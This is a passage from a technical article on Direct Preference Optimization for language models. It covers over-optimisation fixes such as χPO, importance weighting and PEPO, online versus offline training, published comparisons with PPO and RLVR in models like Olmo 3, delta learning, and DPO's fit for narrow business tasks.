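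If the guess is wrong, DPO's policy at β = 0.1 produces the bad rare response 94% of the time, and its average reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. The χPO policy produces it 26% of the time and has an average reward of 0.36, because it still mostly produces the safe response. PPO with the same mistaken rewards would have the same optimum as DPO, so this failure would remain even with fresh samples. A larger β would protect DPO's policy, but would also keep it close to the reference model when the rewards are right.

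The theoretical guarantee compares χPO's policy with any other policy π. With $n$ pairs, its average reward falls short of π's by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

χPO can perform comparably to any policy π that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference model, bounded implicit rewards, and a network that can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. The guarantee also depends on choosing β to suit π, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that adding an SFT term to DPO gives no such guarantee for realistic language models.

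They also tested χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

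Huang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between χPO and DPO with ordinary settings. χPO did better when training ran for longer or used a very small β, but even it got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05.

### Reweighting the dataset

Another correction keeps DPO's loss but gives less weight to pairs that the current policy would rarely write. To see why this might help, consider the DPO loss when the log-ratio gap $h$ is small:

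$$-\log\sigma(\beta h) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the squared term limits how far it widens. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, the two are proportional only while the policy is still close to the reference model.

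Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, restore the match by multiplying each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. In the earlier training step, the log-ratios were +1 and −3, so the weight is $e^{1-3} = e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. If the log-ratios fall to −5 and −10, the weight is about three in ten million, and the pair has almost no influence on the policy, whereas DPO would keep training on it.

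The weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average if the dataset's responses come from the reference model and both models can produce the same responses. Because the weights can be extremely large, Nguyen and colleagues cap them, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias. In a calculation with four possible responses, the weighted squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient at every β they tried. Without weights, the two could point in opposite directions when β was small. Nguyen and colleagues also report less over-optimisation in language models, especially at small β.

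Reweighting can't supply responses that the dataset lacks. Its guarantee holds on average over many possible datasets, but any particular dataset lacks most of the responses that the policy might generate.

### When the source of the responses is unknown

Both corrections assume that the dataset's responses come from the reference model, but in many public datasets they don't. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that doesn't need those probabilities.

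PEPO splits the dataset into $L$ separate parts and trains a low-rank adapter on each, with a version of the DPO loss that learns slightly narrower margins. It then combines the resulting policies by using the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

The correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. Leaving that correction aside, if three policies assign probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.01 to the same summary, PEPO uses the lowest, 0.01, so a summary that only some of the policies overrate gains little.

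To generate a response, the software can draw one from a single policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies assigns to it, divided by the probability under the policy it was drawn from. If this summary came from the first policy, the chance of acceptance would be 0.01/0.20, or 5%. The more the policies disagree, the more attempts this takes. A faster approximation combines the policies token by token.

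As in χPO's guarantee, the error depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy alone. But the guarantee applies only to tables with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. The recommended number of policies grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For the roughly $10^{141}$ possible responses of 30 tokens, the recommendation would be more than 2,200 policies, but two or three worked best in the experiments, so the guarantee doesn't support the practical results.

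Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and used AlpacaEval 2 to compare each method's best epoch with the starting model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate was 76.1% with token-level PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus an SFT term. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. However, PEPO runs several policies for every response, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights that developers could train further.

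### Online and iterative DPO

Developers can also replace the fixed dataset with responses from the policy itself. The loss stays the same, but the pairs change as the policy improves:

1. The current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller compares or scores them. This can be a person, a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks answers.
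3. The software pairs a better response with a worse one, often the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
5. The updated policy generates the next batch.

In online DPO, this cycle repeats at every update. In iterative DPO, the policy generates a large set of responses, trains on all of them, and repeats this for a few rounds, often with new prompts each time. Xu and colleagues also ran DPO iteratively, in tests that the next section covers.

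Both versions give up DPO's largest computational saving, because the policy has to generate text during training, and both need a labeller at that stage too. If the labeller is a reward model as large as the policy, it adds about 10% to DPO's memory use by the earlier calculation, but developers still don't have to train a critic. They can no longer cache all the reference model's log-probabilities before training, although iterative DPO lets them do so at the start of each round.

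### Measuring the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four public datasets. They used IPO's loss instead of DPO's, and the two versions differed only in where the responses came from. They used a model with 11 billion parameters to relabel the data and to stand in for human judges. The online runs used a smaller preference model trained on these labels, so both versions started with the same information. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

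At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpful dialogue. Quality rose and then fell in both the online and offline runs. The team tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so better tuning can't explain the online advantage.

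Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested settings between offline and fully online training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model that generated responses received the policy's latest weights. Offline DPO used only the starting model's responses. A program checked the mathematics answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 general chat prompts.

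| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
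| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates matched fully online training. In chat, refreshing them that rarely made training unstable, but refreshing every five or ten updates gave most of the benefit. Semi-online training is also easier to run efficiently, because many machines can generate responses in parallel between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues found no clear advantage for either the online DPO or the GRPO loss once the responses were fresh, since each did better on some of the tests.

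The online chat models also wrote longer responses as training went on, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but some of the gain may still reflect biases in the reward model's scoring.

### Why fresh responses help

The simplest explanation for online training's advantage over offline training is that it covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run. They reproduced the run by training a new policy on these pairs in their original order. But a policy trained on the same pairs in shuffled order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the responses only needed to be roughly up to date.

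This result suggests that variety alone is not enough, but it fits Song and colleagues' theory. Their argument for online training depends on applying the KL penalty to responses that the current policy is likely to generate. A shuffled dataset mixes those with responses from much earlier or later policies. Tang and colleagues also found that training on pairs generated entirely by a strong, fully trained policy barely improved on the SFT model, while training on pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better. For offline DPO, responses similar to the starting model's own therefore seem more useful than excellent responses from elsewhere. As policy size increased up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly.

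Swamy and colleagues, who proved that the two methods share the same solutions under ideal conditions, offer a different explanation. They argue that judging a response is often easier than writing one, as it was for the routes in the previous section. A reward model can learn this simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by that simple standard. DPO has to learn to write good responses directly from the pairs. On this view, reinforcement learning's advantage should shrink when judging a response is as hard as writing one.

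Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also point to the separate preference model. They note that passing a dataset through a model can't add information to the dataset, so any gain an iterative method makes from the same pairs must come from using them better. Their controlled experiment used a reward model based on Mistral 7B in place of human labellers. They trained Pythia policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and started the preference model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy.

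Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. The separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward, and was also more accurate on newly generated responses. This agrees with the earlier evidence that implicit rewards generalise poorly to unfamiliar wording.

To use this advantage offline, Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model and used its probabilities as soft labels for DPO. As in reward-model distillation, each pair then has a finite target margin. Their full method, DP3O, mixes these soft labels with the original ones. They report results comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time, which suggests that better labels account for much of the gap between offline and iterative DPO in their setting.

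Differences in the source of the labels can't explain all of online DPO's advantage. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, offline and online DPO used the same answer checker or reward model, and the online runs still did much better. But the online runs received labels for responses that the offline run never saw, so the labeller and the fresh responses both contributed. The evidence fits the explanation that a separate model judges unfamiliar responses better than the implicit reward does, and that sampling applies those judgements to the responses the policy currently writes.

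### When sampling reinforces itself

Training on the policy's own responses creates a feedback loop. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse it mainly for IPO, whose best policy has a simple formula. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(s(y)/\beta\big)$$

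Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and 75% of labellers prefer A. Their values of $s$ differ by 0.25, so at β = 0.1 one round multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. If the reference model stays fixed, those odds stay at 12 to 1 in later rounds. If developers replace the reference model with the new policy after each round, the factors multiply, and after three rounds the odds are about 1,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes B, even though a quarter of labellers prefer it.

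With more than two responses, the sampling distribution matters too. Chen and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of consistent preferences, sampling the better responses more often widens the gaps between responses. Over repeated rounds, this can concentrate nearly all the probability on a few of them. If preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can instead oscillate. When it mostly writes A, training favours C, and once it mostly writes C, training favours B. They also identify settings that guarantee stability, and find similar behaviour in DPO.

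Lanchantin and colleagues saw a related loss of variety in practice. In mathematics, the entropy of the policy's next-token choices fell sharply in every run with refreshed responses, and adding a term to keep entropy high didn't reliably prevent it. Keeping the reference model fixed wasn't a safe remedy either, because in online DPO on mathematics it led to a collapse in response length and lower validation rewards. Updating the reference model along with the policy reduced that risk.

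## How DPO compares with PPO in tests and where it is used now

Most direct tests of DPO against PPO date from 2023 and 2024, and their results conflict. DPO performed better in the first comparison, but PPO performed better in later ones in which researchers tuned PPO more carefully. Developers have since adopted reinforcement learning methods simpler than PPO, and several recent open models use one of these together with DPO.

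### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task whose true reward they could measure. A GPT-2 model continued the openings of film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the results were and labelled the preference pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain that result, so PPO must have optimised the objective less well.

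The next test used the Reddit summarisation data and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of the original GPT-J, while the quality of DPO's declined less.

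People also compared the two policies' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the true lead could be small. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when instructed to judge both conciseness and coverage of the important information, but only 47% of the time when instructed to judge coverage alone.

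The team tested how well the policies transferred to other text by having them summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries and PPO won 26%, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have helped it generalise. Lin and colleagues later found that explicit reward models rank news summaries more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. The two findings are compatible, because a policy trained with an accurate reward model can still write worse summaries if the optimisation goes badly.

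The dialogue experiments did not compare DPO with a competent PPO model. The researchers tried a publicly released one, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model without any fine-tuning. As a rough substitute for PPO, they had an SFT model write 128 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer. These experiments established that DPO works on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence that it beats PPO, because they did not show how well PPO could do with more tuning.

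### What tuning did for PPO

Xu and colleagues took up that question in 2024. They started with an ordinary PPO implementation that used batches of 64, then added three changes one after another:

- Advantage normalisation puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale, so that a batch with unusually large rewards doesn't cause an unusually large update.
- Larger batches average away more of the sampling noise.
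- A moving reference model shifts gradually towards the current policy during training, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the policy to the SFT model throughout.

They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to test each version on dialogue, and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model to test each on programming. The APPS column shows the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column shows the share of contest problems solved within 1,000 attempts.

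| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS | CodeContests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Ordinary PPO achieved nearly all of the gain in dialogue, but in programming it made the model worse than SFT alone. With the changes, PPO clearly improved on SFT in programming. A team that tried PPO only with small batches could easily have concluded that it doesn't work for code.

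### Safety and programming contests

The same researchers examined why DPO sometimes does badly. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the safety and helpfulness of each response. In each pair, they marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Evaluation models released with SafeRLHF scored the results. A helpfulness score of zero matches the model that the dataset's creators released.

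| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO after removing pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO after removing pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The extra SFT stage helped because it made the reference model more likely to write text like that in the preference pairs. Filtering out pairs of two safe responses raised safety further but lowered helpfulness, because under the labelling rule only those pairs train the policy to be helpful. After two rounds of iterative DPO, with a reward model as the labeller, 99.7% of the policy's responses were safe, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's.

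The gap was narrower on a general dialogue dataset. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons, DPO's better in 30%, and the two equal in the remaining 28%.

PPO's lead over DPO was widest in programming contests. For each CodeContests problem, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs. Software ran them on the public tests, then submitted ten to the hidden tests. The model solved 22.4% of the test problems when trained with PPO, compared with 15.2% with SFT, 3.2% with iterative DPO and 0% with DPO. The PPO model also beat AlphaCode, an earlier 41-billion-parameter system built for such contests, which solved 16.4%.

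After one epoch, the DPO policy wrote many meaningless fragments of code. The score of zero therefore suggests that training collapsed, and is weak evidence of how DPO would perform in a stable run. The pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. Such programs can share much of their text, which is one of the conditions for likelihood displacement, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether displacement caused the collapse.

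Iterative DPO also did worse than SFT on APPS, even though test cases labelled its programs almost perfectly. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of introductory problems after iterative DPO, compared with 38.6% after SFT and 44.4% after PPO. PPO had no such advantage with the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% after SFT.

### How much the algorithm matters

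Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the effect of the algorithm with that of other choices, such as the preference dataset. They started from Tülu 2, an open SFT model with 13 billion parameters that averaged 56.8 across their 11 benchmarks. DPO on 14 preference datasets gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0, so the worst dataset lowered the score by 5.3 points and the best raised it by 4.2.

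They then used five of those labelled datasets to train models with both DPO and PPO. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from training on one dataset of conversations rated by volunteers, after which PPO scored 79.4 for safety and DPO 67.3. With each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

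Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model. PPO can use such prompts without labelled responses, whereas DPO needs a preference pair for every prompt.

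PPO also did better than DPO with a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It averaged 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with a larger one, compared with 64.1 for DPO. (One sentence in the paper reverses the order.) But even experienced teams can get a bad result from PPO. When the team added extra mathematics and coding prompts to the run with the larger reward model, its average fell to 58.9.

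### Why the studies disagree

Tuning explains part of the conflict between test results. PPO's programming results depended on batch size and other details that the original DPO experiments didn't explore. According to Lambert, it also took people until about autumn 2023, several months after the DPO paper appeared, to work out which data and settings made DPO work.

The results depend even more on the task. In summarisation and dialogue, the two methods performed fairly similarly, and DPO sometimes did better. PPO's largest advantages came in programming, where a test can score any program the policy writes. In those experiments, PPO learned from an almost perfect reward on its own attempts, while ordinary DPO learned only from a fixed set of programs written by people.

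The source of the preference pairs also affects DPO's score. The Reddit pairs came from a model similar to the one Rafailov and colleagues trained. The SafeRLHF pairs were a poor match for a model trained on Alpaca, and an extra SFT stage raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. A poorly matched dataset can therefore make DPO look worse than it would in a pipeline designed for DPO.

Finally, when DPO and PPO perform similarly, the evaluation method can determine which comes out ahead. GPT-4's preference between DPO and PPO summaries changed with the wording of its prompt. Benchmark averages also depend on which skills are tested. In Ivison's results, PPO scored higher than DPO on coding but lower on truthfulness.

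On balance, well-tuned PPO has a modest advantage over DPO in general use and a large one on hard problems with reliable rewards. But none of these comparisons used equal computing for both methods. In the Tülu 3 comparison described earlier, PPO used about 14 times as much machine time as DPO without scoring higher. Since the choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of algorithm, a team might gain more by using the saved resources to get better preference pairs.

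### Reinforcement learning without a critic or reward model

By 2025, DPO had serious alternatives besides PPO. One was GRPO, which, like DPO, works without a critic. For some tasks, a program that checks answers can also replace the reward model. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a full system of this kind. The system checks mathematics answers against a reference solution, runs code on test cases, and uses small programs to check whether responses meet precise constraints in the instructions. Its version of GRPO also leaves out the KL penalty, so training needs no reference model either. It therefore needs slightly less memory than DPO, by the accounting in the background section.

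DPO still avoids the computation of generating responses during training. The Olmo team's reasoning models produced more than 10,000 tokens per response on average during reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generating responses used about 14 times as much computing power as updating the model. The first run took about 15 days, and improved software later cut that to six.

Checkable rewards also have limits. No program can decide whether an apology sounds sincere, so the Olmo team used another language model to score responses in open-ended chat. And if every answer the policy samples for a problem is wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The starting model must therefore already be able to solve some of the problems, so DPO may be useful before reinforcement learning.

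### DPO as a middle stage

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for Olmo's previous generation, with RLVR applied to the best DPO checkpoints. For Olmo 3, the developers tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with different combinations of stages and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. SFT alone scored 70.1. Adding DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding RLVR instead raised it to 71.9, and adding DPO and then RLVR raised it to 74.1.

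Each combination had only one run, so differences of about a point are uncertain, and the pattern across benchmarks is more informative. Where RLVR trained a skill directly, models with and without DPO often finished with similar scores. On benchmarks that RLVR didn't improve, such as the chat test AlpacaEval, the DPO-trained model kept its lead.

The 32-billion-parameter chat model, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, shows how the two stages complement each other.

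| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

DPO produced the largest gain in chat, while reinforcement learning produced the largest gain in competition mathematics. DPO also raised the programming score by 14 points, so its failure on CodeContests in 2024 doesn't mean it is generally unable to learn from code.

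Reinforcement learning kept improving the model for longer than DPO did. The Olmo team ran DPO for a single epoch and tuned the size of the dataset, because stopping early was important for good results. With reinforcement learning, they extended training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps. Its score on IFBench, another test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and overall performance had not levelled off when they stopped. However, its AlpacaEval score fell by about five points.

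### Delta learning

Olmo 3's reasoning models used unusual preference pairs, in which Qwen3 32B generated every chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. Nobody judged the individual pairs, because the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even when both are worse than what the model already writes. SFT can't use this difference because it trains the model to imitate the chosen response itself.

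In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training, and the goal was to increase that number. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed reduced the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings barely changed it.

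The policy added too many headings because the pairs showed that more were better but not how many were enough, and the DPO loss kept rewarding a wider margin.

The effect on general ability was smaller but in the same direction. Geng and colleagues removed UltraFeedback responses that came from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. They then rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3, whose developers had used large models to write responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements to rank them. Pairs from a 3-billion-parameter and a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked as well as the original data on 11 benchmarks, and generating them took about 6% of the computation.

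The chosen responses can't be much worse than what the model being trained would write. Above that threshold, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

The Olmo team likewise found that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers reduced a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on those answers paired with the small model's raised it to 72.9. When the team tried a stronger judge and a newer pool of models for its chat data, the results got worse at first because most of the responses were now good, so the pairs contained little contrast. The team fixed this by including weak models in the pool and using the worst response as the rejected one.

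Delta learning may also explain why Tang and colleagues, in the previous section, gained little from pairs written entirely by a strong policy. The two responses in each pair might have been too similar in quality. Still, Lambert notes that including some of the policy's own responses helps DPO within a complex training recipe.

### Other released models

SmolLM3, a small open model from July 2025, went through SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, according to the Olmo team. Lambert writes that Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, went through a length-normalised form of DPO and then a final round of RLVR. Its DPO stage used partly refreshed responses, which made it less simple than training on a fixed dataset.

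Accounts differ on whether NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family uses DPO. Lambert lists the family as using a mixture of DPO and a related loss that learns from single responses marked good or bad. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes the family's smallest model, states that the released version doesn't rely on DPO because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance.

They did try DPO on one fault, in which the model calls a tool even though the system message provides none. They chose DPO because it was simple and added very little computation. A small amount of it substantially reduced these false calls and also improved accuracy on reasoning tests, although the released model could do without it.

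### Views of DPO in 2026

Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, regards DPO in 2026 as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well when a model has learned from the outputs of many different teacher models, as Olmo has. Most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models, which may be why DPO rarely comes up in accounts of the most capable models.

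The evidence for a ceiling on DPO's performance is more about training on a fixed dataset than about the DPO loss. When Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO with fresh responses, it did about as well as GRPO, but lost much of the simplicity that made it popular.

Researchers also differ on whether DPO can teach new abilities. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes offline preference training as usually reshaping behaviour that a model can already produce. The Olmo team found that DPO made their model more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in 32 attempts, and concluded that training had done more than make its existing solutions more frequent. The survey allows for exceptions, and the Olmo training pairs included answers from a stronger model, which could have introduced new approaches.

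Both the survey and the recent model reports treat the methods as stages to combine, but some current work skips preference pairs. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) adapted a model with 120 billion parameters to five kinds of professional work, including software engineering and reading business documents. They trained a separate low-rank adapter for each, using a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO and no supervised stage. The adapter for documents gained 8 points on AutomationBench, a benchmark that requires tools it hadn't trained with. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which supplies training data, and they compared each adapter with the original model, not with one trained by DPO.

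## Why DPO suits narrow business tasks, and when it does not

A narrow business task covers one kind of request or one group of customers, such as an insurer's replies about water damage or a furniture shop's product descriptions. The prompts are similar, and the firm has a house standard that its staff can recognise more easily than they can write down. A claims manager may notice that a reply sounds cold but be unable to state a rule that would have prevented it. DPO can use that judgement directly, because its labels record only which of two responses is better.

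Companies that sell DPO as a service recommend it for narrow business tasks. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* presents it as a way to learn subjective preferences that are hard to define. AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to tuning Amazon's Nova models, lists brand voice, tone and expert feedback among its uses. These vendors stand to gain from their advice and give no test results with it, so their reasons need checking one at a time.

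### Pairs from everyday work

Many firms already produce preference pairs in their ordinary work. When a model drafts a reply and an employee rewrites it before sending, the edited reply can be the chosen response and the draft the rejected one. A manager who picks the better of two versions of a product description also produces a pair.

Edited drafts have an advantage over public preference data because the rejected response comes from the firm's own model. Tang and colleagues found that such pairs suit offline training.

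If an employee changes only the last sentence of a draft, everything before it cancels out of the margin, so the pair trains the model only on the ending. This makes the training precise, but pairs with very similar responses are also prone to likelihood displacement. Adding an SFT term counters this, and Together AI's hosted service offers the term as an optional setting, according to its guide, *Preference fine-tuning*.

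Employees also don't edit good drafts, so the pairs come mostly from cases the model handled badly. A policy trained only on those pairs may get worse at routine cases.

Other kinds of feedback need more work. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of preference data, alongside comparisons and scores. But a thumbs-down concerns a single response, and DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. The firm has to obtain a better response to pair with it, or use a loss such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad.

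Clicks are plentiful but make poor labels. Each visitor to a shop's website usually sees only one description of a product, so the shop has to compare groups of visitors. If 5.2% click after seeing one version and 4.8% after seeing the other, the shop needs about 23,000 visitors per version before that gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. Page position, price and pictures also affect clicks. An exaggerated description can attract clicks and then lead to returns, so purchases that customers keep are a better signal, though slower to collect.

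### What a narrow range of prompts covers

Suppose 20 kinds of request account for nearly all of an insurer's emails. A dataset of 2,000 preference pairs would then hold about 100 examples of each kind. A general assistant might face 2,000 kinds of request, so a dataset of the same size would hold only one example of each, and a single wrong label could decide what the policy learns about that kind.

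Rare requests barely affect the average. A type of request that makes up one in a thousand emails has a 13.5% chance of not appearing in any of the 2,000 pairs, and it may be the one where a mistake does the most harm. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech handles this in its customer support. T-Tech sorts conversations by issue and trains separate models for each group. Where a group has too few good examples, the model only makes suggestions, and employees approve every important step.

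Similar prompts don't guarantee similar responses. The same email can have many different answers, and DPO can still shift the policy's probability towards replies that nobody has rated. This is easier to notice in a narrow task, because a few hundred test prompts represent it fairly well but would cover very little of what people ask a general assistant.

### Tone, format and missing knowledge

In the view of Zhao and colleagues, offline preference training mostly reshapes what a model can already do. Tone and format fit this view because a current model can write a warm reply or a three-line product description without further training, and the firm mainly wants it to do so more consistently.

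A team can check this before training by sampling 20 responses to each test prompt. If one response in ten meets the house standard, the 20 samples have an 88% chance of including at least one good response. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is 2%, and DPO has very few good responses to reinforce, as in the earlier route-finding experiment.

Company procedures are often missing from a general model altogether. T-Tech's models predict an employee's next step, such as opening a procedure, filling in a field or sending a message. Given the same record of a session, Gemini 3 Pro predicted the right type of step 47.8% of the time, while Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 79.2% after SFT on the company's logs. Gemini predicted the whole step correctly, including details such as which button to press, 32.9% of the time, compared with 65.5% for Qwen.

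Borovkov and colleagues considered writing the procedures into the prompts an enormous amount of work and didn't do it, so a better-prompted or newer model might close part of the gap. Preference pairs would close it only indirectly. A pair can record that opening the account screen was better than sending a message, but a model needs many correct examples to learn when that is true.

### One run per segment, and a dataset people can read

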